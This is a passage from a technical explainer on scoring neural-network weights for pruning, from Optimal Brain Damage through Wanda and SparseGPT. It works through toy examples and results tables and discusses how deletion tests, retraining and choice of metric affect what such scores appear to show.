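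h = (second derivative of the loss with respect to unit i's weighted sum) × a_j²

averaged over the examples. The sending unit's activation a_j enters squared, which is how the score takes account of the difference in size between x1 and x2. The full Hessian is another matter. It had about 6.5 million entries for the network that Le Cun and colleagues used, and would have about 5 × 10^19 for a model with 7 billion weights.

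Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula in 1989 on their digit-recognition network of 2,578 parameters, with about 9,300 training examples. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same plot. The summed saliencies predicted the loss well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to interactions between the deleted parameters, which became more important, and to higher-order terms, which grew because the parameters left to delete were larger.

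With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on either the training or the test data. That is nearly twice the number of deletions for which the formula was accurate. The formula does not account for the other weights adapting.

They also charted the saliencies in an older network with 10,000 parameters, and were surprised to find that several large groups were expendable. Removing the second-to-last layer halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. Saliency is relative to a particular loss, and here the loss was a poor proxy for how well the network classified digits.

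### Optimal Brain Surgeon

A few years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions that Optimal Brain Damage drops. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and at the same time changes all the others in the way that best compensates. It still assumes that the network is at a minimum and that the loss is quadratic, so the task is to minimize

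½·δᵀHδ, subject to δ_q = −w_q

where δ is the vector of all weight changes, H is the Hessian and w_q is the weight to delete. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into an extra term, λ·(δ_q + w_q). Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −λ·H⁻¹e_q, where e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then fixes λ at w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting this back gives the best adjustment and its cost:

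δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq)·H⁻¹e_q

saliency of w_q = ½·w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is just 1/h_qq, and the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage.

A network with two weights shows the difference. Let y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, where each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The target equals the output, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The Hessian is then the covariance matrix of the inputs, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125, which is exactly how much the loss increases if that weight is deleted and the other stays at 0.5.

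The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore gives each weight a saliency of ½ × 0.25 / 5.26 = 0.024, about a fifth as much. The inputs carry nearly the same information, so after one weight is deleted, raising the other from 0.5 to 0.95 offsets most of the resulting error.

Deleting both weights increases the loss by ½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.475. The Optimal Brain Damage scores add up to 0.25, and the Optimal Brain Surgeon scores add up to 0.0475, a tenth of the true increase. If the correlation were −0.9 instead, the two weights' contributions would nearly cancel, and deleting both would increase the loss by only 0.025, much less than the 0.125 from deleting either one without adjusting the other.

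The saliency of 0.125 measures how much the network uses the weight as it now stands, while 0.024 measures how much worse the network would perform without the weight after adapting. The smaller score is more relevant for compression. Someone trying to find which connections now carry out a computation needs the larger one, because a weight can be heavily used and still be replaceable.

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse of the whole Hessian. Hassibi and Stork approximate the Hessian by an average over the training examples,

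H ≈ (1/P)·Σ_k X_k·X_kᵀ

where P is the number of examples and X_k is the vector of slopes of the network's output with respect to every weight on example k. They leave out a term that is proportional to the network's errors, which are small after successful training. In this form, one pass through the data can update the inverse directly, example by example. The work still grows with P·n² for n weights.

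Optimal Brain Surgeon did well on the small networks of the time. In a nine-weight network that had learned the XOR function (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after either of the first two deletions, while Optimal Brain Surgeon kept it at zero without retraining. On three benchmark problems based on logical rules, it reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Every Hessian that Hassibi and Stork examined was far from diagonal, so correlated weights like those in the example seem to be normal.

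### Weight times gradient

Both of these methods discard the gradient because it should be zero at a minimum. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, rely on the gradient alone. They attach a switch c_j to each weight, which multiplies the weight by 1 if the connection is present and by 0 if it is absent. Trying every switch would again take one measurement per weight, so they let the switches vary continuously and compute the slope of the loss at c_j = 1:

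∂L/∂c_j = w_j·∂L/∂w_j

The SNIP score is the absolute value of this slope, divided by the sum of the absolute values for all weights. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for the whole network.

The method is meant for untrained networks, where gradients are large. Lee and colleagues score the random initial weights using a single batch of about 100 examples, delete most of them, and train the rest. A digit classifier with 267,000 parameters had an error of 1.6% after losing 95% of its weights, compared with 1.7% for the full network. With 98% deleted, the error was 2.4%. They take the absolute value because a connection that currently raises the loss still has a strong influence on it, and training may make that influence useful. Since the network has not learned anything yet, a high score predicts that a connection will be useful after training.

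The scores also depend on the examples used to compute them. When Lee and colleagues used a batch containing only images of the digit 0, the surviving weights in the first layer were mostly those connected to the pixels that make up a 0. Scores from a narrow sample can help identify the connections relevant to one task, but they are a poor guide to which connections matter for the network's other uses.

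Lee and colleagues object that magnitude and Hessian scores both depend on the scale of the weights. Under the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, this is true of magnitude but not of the Hessian scores. Multiplying a weight by c multiplies w² by c² and divides the curvature by c², so ½·h·w² stays the same. In the rescaled toy network, w2 is 5 and v2 is 0.1. The curvature for w2 is 0.1² × 4 = 0.04, and its saliency is ½ × 0.04 × 25 = 0.5, as before. Weight times gradient is also unchanged, because the gradient is divided by c.

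The gradient also matters for trained networks if they are not at a minimum. In the toy network with a target of 0.5·x2, deleting w1 helps, but Optimal Brain Damage still gives w1 a saliency of 0.005. The slope for w1 is also 0.005, so the gradient term for deleting it is −2 × 0.005 = −0.01. Adding the two terms gives the correct change, −0.005.

By this measure, harmful weights are common in real networks. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, deleted the parameters in the first layer of a small digit classifier one at a time and measured the loss on 1,000 held-out images. About 35% of the deletions lowered the loss, and this share hardly changed during training. But later in training, deleting the ten most harmful of 200 parameters together raised the loss, sometimes by more than deleting ten at random. Evci got better results by ranking parameters by the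 absolute value of their estimated effect and deleting those with the smallest values first.

### Squared gradients and Fisher information

Weight times gradient fails at the end of training because the average gradient is close to zero for every weight, including the important ones. Different examples produce gradients of opposite sign, which cancel in the average.

Suppose a phrase is followed by "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and a language model has learned to give each a probability of 0.5. One weight of size 1, multiplying an activation of 1, adds 1 to the score for "cat". The gradient of the loss with respect to this weight is −0.5 when the next word is "cat" and +0.5 when it is "dog". The average gradient is zero, so the estimate from weight times gradient is also zero. But deleting the weight would lower the probability of "cat" to 0.27 and raise the average loss by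 0.120.

Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents the cancellation. The mean square is 0.25, and putting it in place of the curvature gives ½ × 0.25 × 1² = 0.125, close to the true 0.120. In general, the Fisher information of a weight is

F_k = mean of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_k)²

where x is an input from the data, p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to output y, and y is drawn from the model's own predictions. The score is then ½·F_k·w_k². It estimates how far deleting the weight would move the output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the model's probabilities match the data, F_k also equals the curvature of the loss, and the score agrees with Optimal Brain Damage.

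Hassibi and Stork note that their method leads to the Fisher information matrix if cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, replaces squared error. Turner and colleagues use the same quantity to measure the effectiveness of virtual weights.

Many programs use a shortcut called the empirical Fisher, which takes y from the data instead of from the model's predictions. The squared gradients are then those of the training loss. The shortcut worked in the cat-and-dog example because the model's probabilities were right. It fails in the toy network, where the error is zero on every example, so all the gradients and empirical Fisher scores are zero even though deleting w2 would raise the loss by 0.5. Language models are less prone to this problem because text is never fully predictable, but a classifier that fits its training data perfectly can have scores close to zero.

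A related error comes from averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them or taking their absolute values, because gradients from different examples can cancel. If a batch contains one "cat" and one "dog" whose gradients are equal and opposite, the average is zero, and so is its square. Fisher scores strictly need a separate gradient for each example, which takes more computation than ordinary training.

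Even an exact Fisher score doesn't show whether a change helps or hurts. If we treat the toy network's output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, w1 scores 0.005 whether the target contains x1 or not.

### Wanda

Large language models made size a much worse guide than it had been in image classifiers. Once transformers reach about 6 billion parameters, a few of the numbers in the residual stream become roughly 100 times as large as the rest, as earlier work had found. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built their score, called Wanda, around this observation:

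score of W_ij = |W_ij|·‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to output unit i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens of a sample text. Computing the score requires running the model on the sample but does not require gradients.

Ilin and Richtárik (2026) show in *QK-Wanda* that the Wanda score is an exact measure of how much deleting a single connection changes the matrix's own output. Deleting W_ij changes output i by −W_ij·x_j on each token and leaves the matrix's other outputs unchanged. The squared changes sum to W_ij²·‖X_j‖², which is the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues describe the score as a kind of Optimal Brain Damage applied to each unit separately, with the unit's output in place of the training loss.

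Wanda therefore does not account for anything after the matrix. In the toy network, using typical input sizes in place of the sums, w1 scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and w2 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. Squaring these scores and halving the results gives 0.02 and 0.5. The value for w2 is right only because v2 is 1. The value for w1 is four times too high because the next weight, v1, halves the signal.

Wanda deals with the missing information by comparing weights only within one output unit, so at 50% sparsity every unit loses half of its incoming weights. For language models, this works better than ranking all the weights in a matrix together. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, the perplexity was 7.26 with a separate ranking for each output unit and 7.95 with one ranking per matrix. They found no such advantage for image classifiers.

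Ranking within a unit also protects Wanda from rescaling. Suppose we multiply all the incoming weights of ReLU unit i by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Three things follow:

- The scores of the unit's incoming weights all rise by the factor c, so their order stays the same.
- The unit's activation also rises by the factor c. This cancels the change in its outgoing weights, so their scores stay exactly the same.
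- No other scores change.

Pruning therefore keeps the same weights. If it ranked all the weights in the matrix together, a large c would make it keep unit i's weights in place of its neighbours'. In the rescaled toy network, for example, the score of w2 rises from 1 to 10 while the score of v2 stays at 1, although neither weight has become more important.

The same ablation shows that most of the damage from magnitude pruning came from comparing weights on inputs of different sizes. Perplexity was 17.29 when Sun and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude across a whole matrix, but 8.86 when they compared only weights that share an input. Wanda also gave 8.86 under that restriction, because weights that share an input multiply the same activation, and its size can't affect their order.

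### SparseGPT

Wanda ignores correlations between inputs, so it gives the two weights of 0.5 in the earlier example equal scores and deletes one without adjusting the other. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found a way to use Optimal Brain Surgeon on large models by applying it to one matrix at a time. For a weight matrix W with sample inputs X, they look for a sparse matrix Ŵ that minimizes

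‖WX − ŴX‖_F²

This loss is exactly quadratic, and its Hessian is proportional to XXᵀ, which is the same for every output unit. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, XXᵀ has about 17 million entries, few enough to store easily.

The inverse is harder to handle, because units that have lost different weights need different inverses to best adjust the weights they have left. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by going through the inputs of every unit from left to right. After deleting a weight, they adjust only the same unit's weights further to the right. All units can then share one sequence of inverses, and the computation grows with the cube of the layer's width instead of the fourth power. They choose which weights to delete one block of 128 inputs at a time, so that they can take earlier adjustments into account.

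The score for each weight is w² / [H⁻¹]_jj, where the inverse covers only the inputs not yet processed. This is fine for compression but awkward for measuring connections, because the score depends on the order of the inputs. In the correlated example, the two weights play identical roles in the network, but the left one scores 0.024 (after halving, to match the earlier formula) and the right one scores 0.125. The left weight scores lower because the right one can make up for its loss, while no weight remains to make up for the loss of the right one.

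SparseGPT is also more sensitive to rescaling. It compares the weights of different output units within a block, so multiplying one unit's incoming weights by a large factor c makes them less likely to be removed.

In 2023 these methods changed what seemed possible without retraining. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on one graphics processor. Its perplexity went from 8.35 to 8.21, while magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000. Sun and colleagues then showed that Wanda did about as well on the LLaMA models at 50% sparsity:

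| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

For LLaMA-7B, computing the scores took half a second with Wanda and more than three minutes with SparseGPT, not counting the time to run the model on the sample text. Adjusting the remaining weights didn't improve Wanda's results when 50% of the weights were removed, but at 70% it lowered the perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7. The adjustment becomes useful when so many weights are removed that the errors are no longer small.

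### One-shot scores in 2026

Three years later, the best pruning methods were only slightly better than Wanda and SparseGPT at moderate sparsity. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven published methods and plain magnitude under the same conditions. At 50% sparsity on LLaMA-7B, Wanda raised perplexity to 1.279 times its original value and SparseGPT raised it to 1.272 times. RIA, a 2024 method, reached 1.254. According to *CRePE* (2026), RIA improves on Wanda by dividing each weight by the sums of its row and column. The best published method tested, Pruner-Zero, reached 1.213. It also dates from 2024 and was found by an automated search over possible formulas.

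An AI system built by Sadalski and colleagues then found a variant of Pruner-Zero that reached 1.195. The variant compares weights across a whole matrix, whereas Wanda worked by comparing them within each output unit. This may work for Pruner-Zero because it uses gradients, which carry information about the rest of the network and may make scores comparable across units. The lead over the other methods may be partly an artefact, because Pruner-Zero and its variant took their gradients from WikiText-2, the collection of articles that also supplied the test text. The other methods used only general web text.

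Other recent work changes what Wanda and SparseGPT preserve. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the size of each input in Wanda's score with how much that input differs between pairs of tokens. For random pairs, the mean squared difference is twice the variance, so an input that is always 10 adds nothing to the new score but a lot to Wanda's. The paper uses the new score only for the matrices that expand the residual stream in each MLP. On Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it consistently did better than Wanda, and the matching change to SparseGPT helped at every sparsity from 50% to 75%. Subtracting the average activation instead performed almost the same, so most of the gain over Wanda seems to come from ignoring the constant part of each input.

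*F-WANDA* (2026) extends Wanda to account for later layers, which the original method leaves out. It computes an empirical Fisher value for each output unit with one extra backward pass, then uses these values to shift the pruning budget between units.

Ilin and Richtárik use both the query and key matrices to score each query or key weight, since these weights affect the model only through the products of queries and keys. They multiply a query weight's squared Wanda score by the squared size of the matching key coordinate, and a key weight's squared Wanda score by the squared size of the matching query coordinate. Multiplying a query coordinate by c and dividing the matching key coordinate by c leaves these scores unchanged, so the weights in both matrices can be ranked together.

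Their results show that a local score can accurately measure the effect on the next step of the computation and still give a wrong estimate of the effect on the model. With 80% of the query and key weights removed, the new score cut the perplexity of Llama-2-70B from 4.55 to 3.63. On Llama-3.1-70B, it also preserved the products better than Wanda did, with an error of 3.27% instead of 5.27%, but the perplexity rose from 4.98 to 18.89.

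At high sparsity, all one-shot scores fail. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, compared methods on LLaMA-2-7B, whose original perplexity in their tests was 5.47:

| Method | 70% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | about 50,000 | about 110,000 | about 48,000 |
| Wanda | 77.1 | 2,226 | 6,477 |
| SparseGPT | 27.8 | 119.4 | 1,369 |
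| ALPS | 18.9 | 48.2 | 232.2 |
| ELSA | 12.4 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| ETAPS | 11.0 | 14.2 | 21.0 |

ALPS solves SparseGPT's reconstruction problem more thoroughly. ELSA and ETAPS train the model while pruning it, on 32,768 text sequences instead of the 128 that the one-shot methods use, so better scores may not be the only reason for their lead.

Randrianantenaina and colleagues developed ETAPS, which deletes weights in 32 stages and trains a small share of the remaining ones after each stage. It scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by its average absolute gradient. SNIP's score is similar, but ETAPS takes the absolute value before averaging over batches, which reduces the cancellation that makes SNIP useless at the end of training. ETAPS also recomputes the scores at every stage, so in the correlated example it would show that the second weight had become far more important once the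 first was gone.

The table below compares the main scores. In the cost column, n is the number of weights in the network and d is the width of a layer.

| Score | Formula | Data needed | Cost | Unaffected by ReLU rescaling? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | abs(w) | None | Almost none | No | Ignores activations and the rest of the network |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½·h_kk·w_k² | Labelled examples | Similar to computing a gradient | Yes | Ignores interactions between weights |
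| Optimal Brain Surgeon | ½·w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq | Training examples | Grows with n² per example | Yes, apart from a small constant added to H | Impractical for large networks; low scores for weights that are in use but replaceable |
| SNIP | abs(w·∂L/∂w), normalized | One labelled batch | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | Close to zero for all weights at the end of training |
| Fisher | ½·F_k·w_k² | Inputs; the empirical version also needs targets | One gradient per example | Yes | Doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful effects; ignores interactions |
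| Wanda | abs(W_ij)·‖X_j‖ | Sample inputs | Forward passes, then work growing with d² | The ranking within each output unit is; the scores are not | Ignores later layers and correlated inputs |
| SparseGPT | w² / [H⁻¹]_jj, with H = XXᵀ | Sample inputs | Forward passes, then work growing with d³ | No, because different output units compete | Ignores later layers; scores depend on the order of the inputs |

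## Checking a score by removing connections

A connection's score is meant to predict the effect of deleting it, so the direct check is to delete the connection and measure the loss. Nobody can test several billion weights one at a time, so researchers usually delete large groups in the order given by the score. The perplexities at 50% and 70% sparsity in the last section came from such tests. Each is one point on a curve of perplexity against sparsity, and the whole curve is much more informative when compared with a baseline.

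### Deletion curves

The basic test has five steps:

1. Score every connection, using one set of examples.
2. Delete the lowest-scoring 10%, then 20%, and so on, measuring the loss each time on different examples.
3. Start again from the intact network and delete from the top of the ranking.
4. Do the same in random order, several times, and in order of weight magnitude.
5. Plot the loss against the density for every order.

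If a score is good, the loss stays flat for a long time when the lowest-scoring connections are deleted first, and rises immediately when the highest-scoring ones are deleted first. Both tests are necessary because a score can correctly identify the useless connections and still rank the useful ones badly.

The toy network is small enough to calculate every curve exactly. Suppose again that x1 always equals 0.05·x2. The loss after each number of deletions is then:

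| Order of deletion | 1 weight | 2 weights | 3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest saliency first | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.605 |
| Highest saliency first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.605 |
| Highest first, saliencies recomputed each time | 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Random (average over all choices) | 0.253 | 0.488 | 0.605 |
| Smallest magnitude first | 0.005 or 0.5 (tie) | 0.605 | 0.605 |

With two deletions, magnitude does worse than chance. But deleting two weights at random could give a loss of 0.005, 0.5 or 0.605, so one random run is a poor baseline. Random runs differ less in a large network, but it still takes several to see how much they differ.

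Random deletion over the whole network is also too easy a baseline, because deleting by score may do better just by removing the right number of weights from each layer. A fairer control deletes random weights but removes the same number from each layer. In the toy network, the two weights with the lowest saliency are in different layers. Deleting them gives a loss of 0.005, while deleting one random weight from each of those layers gives an average loss of 0.429. The difference must come from which weights were deleted within each layer.

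A control can also match the magnitudes of the deleted weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests the effect of deleting 1,000 selected weights from language models. For the control, it divides each matrix's weights into ten bins by magnitude and randomly draws as many weights from each bin as the selected set has in that bin. If deleting the selected weights still does more damage, neither their magnitudes nor their distribution across the matrices can easily explain the difference.

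Pruning by score often preserves more performance than pruning at random. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), removing neurons according to their activations preserved more of a language model's performance than removing them at random, for every model and pruning level tested. The comparison used two random seeds, which is enough to make a consistent gap believable but only enough to estimate the spread roughly.

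### Choices that change the curve

**The replacement value.** Deleting a weight replaces its contribution, w·x, with zero. One can also replace the contribution with its average over the data or its value on another random example. Suppose x2 has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 1.44, which fits its mean square of 4. Replacing w2's contribution with zero then raises the loss by 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the mean and 0.36 for a random example's value.

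The choice of replacement value can even reverse a ranking. If x2 were 2 on every example, replacing its contribution with the mean would change nothing, and w2 would rank below w1 as long as x1 varied at all. Zero replacement measures how much the network relies on the whole contribution, including any constant part, while mean replacement measures how much it relies on the contribution's variation between examples. The mean is usually fairer for compression because a bias can absorb the constant part, as in Asiaee's method.

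In a deep network, a zero may also push later units to values they never take in normal use, which may cause some of the damage. The mean isn't always safer, because if an activation is always either 0 or 10, its mean of 5 could be a more unusual input to the rest of the network than 0. A value from another example is realistic on its own but may not fit with the other activations on the current example.

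Deleting weights one at a time can't show what happens when a weight and its substitute are both removed, as with the two correlated inputs in the last section. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, tested how much this matters for SNIP. Deleting a group of weights with low SNIP scores should change the loss very little. But on an untrained VGG-16, an image classifier, SNIP's selections rarely did better on this measure than those of other methods, and selecting by magnitude alone sometimes did better than SNIP. The problem was worst at high sparsity. Arora and Teuscher attribute it to interactions between weights, which SNIP ignores.

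Removing one connection can change the scores of the others. In the toy network, v2 has a high saliency until w2 is removed, then a saliency of zero because its input is zero. An experimenter who keeps using the old scores will remove v2 next, which does no further damage. If they recompute the scores, they will remove w1 or v1 instead, which cuts the other path.

In larger networks, the effect of recomputing scores during pruning depends on the score and the sparsity. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, recomputed SNIP's scores 100 times while pruning image classifiers, and this hardly changed accuracy at the moderate sparsities they studied. Rankings can also stay similar after retraining. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) removed half of the 256 channels in a model of atomic systems,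 retrained it and scored the remaining channels again. The rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels were the same, compared with about two expected by chance.

The damage that deletions appear to do can depend heavily on the evaluation text. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compared four weight-only scores for choosing which neurons to remove from Llama-3.2 models. With the best of them, perplexity rose by 54% on WikiText and by 230% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes that the result also depends on the examples used for scoring and on how the deletions are divided between layers. A comparison of two scores should therefore keep both the same.

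### Retraining can hide a bad ranking

Suppose someone deletes w2, one of the two most important weights in the toy network, and then retrains the network. Since x2 is always 20 times x1, the target x1 + 0.5·x2 equals 11·x1. Retraining can therefore bring the loss back to zero just by raising the product w1·v1 from 1 to 11. A ranking that put w2 last would look perfect if it were judged by the loss after retraining.

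The retraining confound is that good performance after retraining may mean the network has relearned what it lost, not that the score identified the right weights. In Asiaee's image transformer, for example, the best result came from removing units at random.

Language models have the same problem, even when the repair is much lighter than full retraining. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) pruned models by magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT, then adjusted the remaining weights to reconstruct the output of each part of the model. Without the adjustment, there were large gaps between magnitude and the other two scores. With it, the gaps disappeared as the models got larger, and magnitude sometimes slightly outperformed SparseGPT. The choice of score therefore matters less for compression, but results after reconstruction can't show which score measures importance best.

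Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pruned models with models trained from random weights. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They trained the other models, which had the same reduced architecture, on either 50 or 250 billion tokens. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity, with average accuracy on eight benchmarks in brackets.

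| What was removed | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights, chosen by Wanda | 8.37 (68.1%) | 10.66 (61.6%) | 8.57 (67.2%) |
| Whole layers | 9.41 (64.4%) | 10.77 (60.7%) | 9.01 (66.2%) |

The surviving weights were clearly a better starting point than random ones. But a model that started from random weights and had as much training in total came close to the Wanda model and beat the one that had lost whole layers. Even the large advantage at 50 billion tokens doesn't prove that Wanda ranked the weights well, because any half of a trained model's weights might be a better starting point than random ones. To test the ranking, one would have to delete random weights from the same trained model and retrain it in the same way.

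The simplest protection is to measure the loss before any retraining. But if the score is meant to predict how well a network will train, retraining is unavoidable, and the controls have to go through the same training.

### Shuffling the deletions within each layer

Frankle and colleagues ran such controls on SNIP, plain magnitude, GraSP and SynFlow, four methods for pruning untrained networks. GraSP is designed to preserve the flow of gradients through the network. SynFlow, like path-magnitude, scores a weight by the paths that run through it, and it recomputes the scores as it prunes. Each method produces a mask, the pattern of kept and deleted weights.

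They used three image classifiers of the ResNet family and a VGG-16, training each pruned network in full and repeating every experiment three or five times. The controls changed one thing at a time:

- **Shuffling** moved the deletions to random positions within the same layer, so each layer still lost the same fraction of its weights.
- **Reinitializing** kept the mask but drew new random starting values for the surviving weights.
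- **Inverting** deleted the highest-scoring weights and kept the lowest-scoring ones.

Shuffling did not reduce the accuracy of any of the four methods, and sometimes improved it. Reinitializing made no difference either. The methods had usefully determined only how many weights to delete from each layer. SNIP's stated aim was to identify important connections, but random connections in the same proportions in each layer did just as well.

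Before training, a weight's typical magnitude depends only on its layer, so pruning by magnitude with a single threshold determines only what fraction of each layer's weights is removed. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer's weights the same variance, magnitude pruning became equivalent to random pruning.

Shuffling improved SynFlow because it countered a side effect of recomputing the scores. Once a unit loses an outgoing weight, fewer paths run through its incoming weights, so their scores fall and the next round is more likely to delete them. At the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training kept full accuracy, SynFlow had removed 52% of the channels in VGG-16 entirely, and shuffling reduced this to zero.

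Inverting the rankings lowered accuracy for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow, but this doesn't by itself show that the rankings were right. Inverting also changes how many weights each layer loses, so a method can pass this test just because it removes a suitable proportion of weights from each layer. GraSP failed even this test, with the same accuracy whichever end of its ranking was deleted.

With magnitude pruning after training, by contrast, the ranking did contain information about particular weights. On ResNet-20, this method kept full accuracy up to 73.8% sparsity, but only up to 49% with a shuffled mask or new starting values. Magnitude pruning became sensitive to these changes early, after about 5,000 of ResNet-20's roughly 62,600 training steps. SNIP also became more sensitive when used on trained networks, though on VGG-16 it still did about as well with its mask shuffled.

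*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020), published in the same month, reached a similar conclusion with two checks. One computed the scores from corrupted training data, and the other rearranged the surviving weights within each layer. Several methods for pruning at initialization did as well as before in both checks. Random pruning within each layer, with the fraction to keep set by a simple rule that uses no data, worked about as well as those methods, or better. A method that prunes trained networks and keeps the trained values did lose accuracy when its mask was rearranged. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, had some concerns about the lack of iterative pruning and large-scale results.

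Newer experiments support the main finding but weaken the contrast with trained networks. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using both ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, whose weights are probability distributions. After each round of training, they deleted a fifth of the remaining weights by magnitude and reset the rest to their starting values. Twenty rounds left about 1.2% of the weights.

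The original masks were the best throughout. Shuffling over the whole network, or giving every layer the same sparsity, removed their advantage. But for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling within layers gave comparable accuracy, even though the masks came from trained networks. The exact combination of mask and starting values mattered a lot only in a small vision transformer. So the proportion of connections kept in each layer can explain much of a ranking's success after training too, and how much depends on the architecture.

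Arora and Teuscher show that a mask for a network near the start of training can contain information about which weights to keep, not just how many to keep in each layer. Their method searches for the whole mask at once instead of scoring each weight separately. Shuffling its masks within layers or inverting them lowered accuracy. With 1.44% of the weights left, a ResNet-20 pruned this way reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.7% for SNIP and 70.2% for SynFlow. They pruned after a short period of training, but a variant that pruned before any training also passed the checks. An untrained network may therefore contain information about which weights to keep, even though SNIP and SynFlow fail the checks. Scoring weights one at a time may be unable to extract it.

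### When outcome measures disagree

For language models, the loss or the accuracy often fails to capture what the deletions did, although everything so far assumes that it does. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens don't depend on the ability in question. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains one crucial name, and pruning cuts the probability of that name from 0.9 to 0.01. The average loss rises by only 0.0045, which would raise a perplexity of 6 to 6.03. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this point, in which a model can make a confident mistake on an input while its average loss on that input gets arbitrarily close to zero.

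According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), the benchmark LLM-KICK showed that pruned models get significantly worse at knowledge-intensive tasks when 25–30% of their connections are removed, while perplexity hardly rises. Models pruned in regular patterns that suit the hardware lost over 97% of their accuracy on a set of factual questions but still had reasonable perplexities.

Perplexity can even improve while a model gets much worse at writing programs. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) pruned mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks called experts. Deleting half of one model's experts at random lowered its perplexity on code from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell by 57.9 percentage points. Researchers measure perplexity by giving the model the correct preceding text at each step.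 To write a program, the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes, and the pruned model ended up repeating itself.

Accuracy depends on how the questions are asked. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of the language model Qwen3-8B, then tested it on questions about short passages in nine languages. They scored the same questions in several ways. The first two rows below cover half of the questions.

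| Measure | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single most likely answer is correct | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten sampled answers is correct | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| The model picks the correct answer from four options | 90.0% | 86.8% |

The deleted weights hardly mattered when judged by the sampled answers, but they mattered a lot when judged by the answers a user would normally get. Wen and colleagues also tested the pruned model on questions that the intact model had answered correctly both with and without options. The pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produce the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In such cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 possible tokens, so it was usually just behind the top-ranked token. In Swahili, pruning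 lowered accuracy by 23.5 percentage points, but by only 5.5 points when the prompt included one worked example.

The average also hides differences between languages. Open-answer accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, but on a test with 95% English and 5% Swahili questions, the average drop would be about 2.1 points. The activations Wanda used came from English text. Using text in many languages helped, but it improved open answers and multiple choice about equally, so the gap between them remained. Smaller Qwen3 models, however, lost at least as much accuracy on multiple choice as on open answers.

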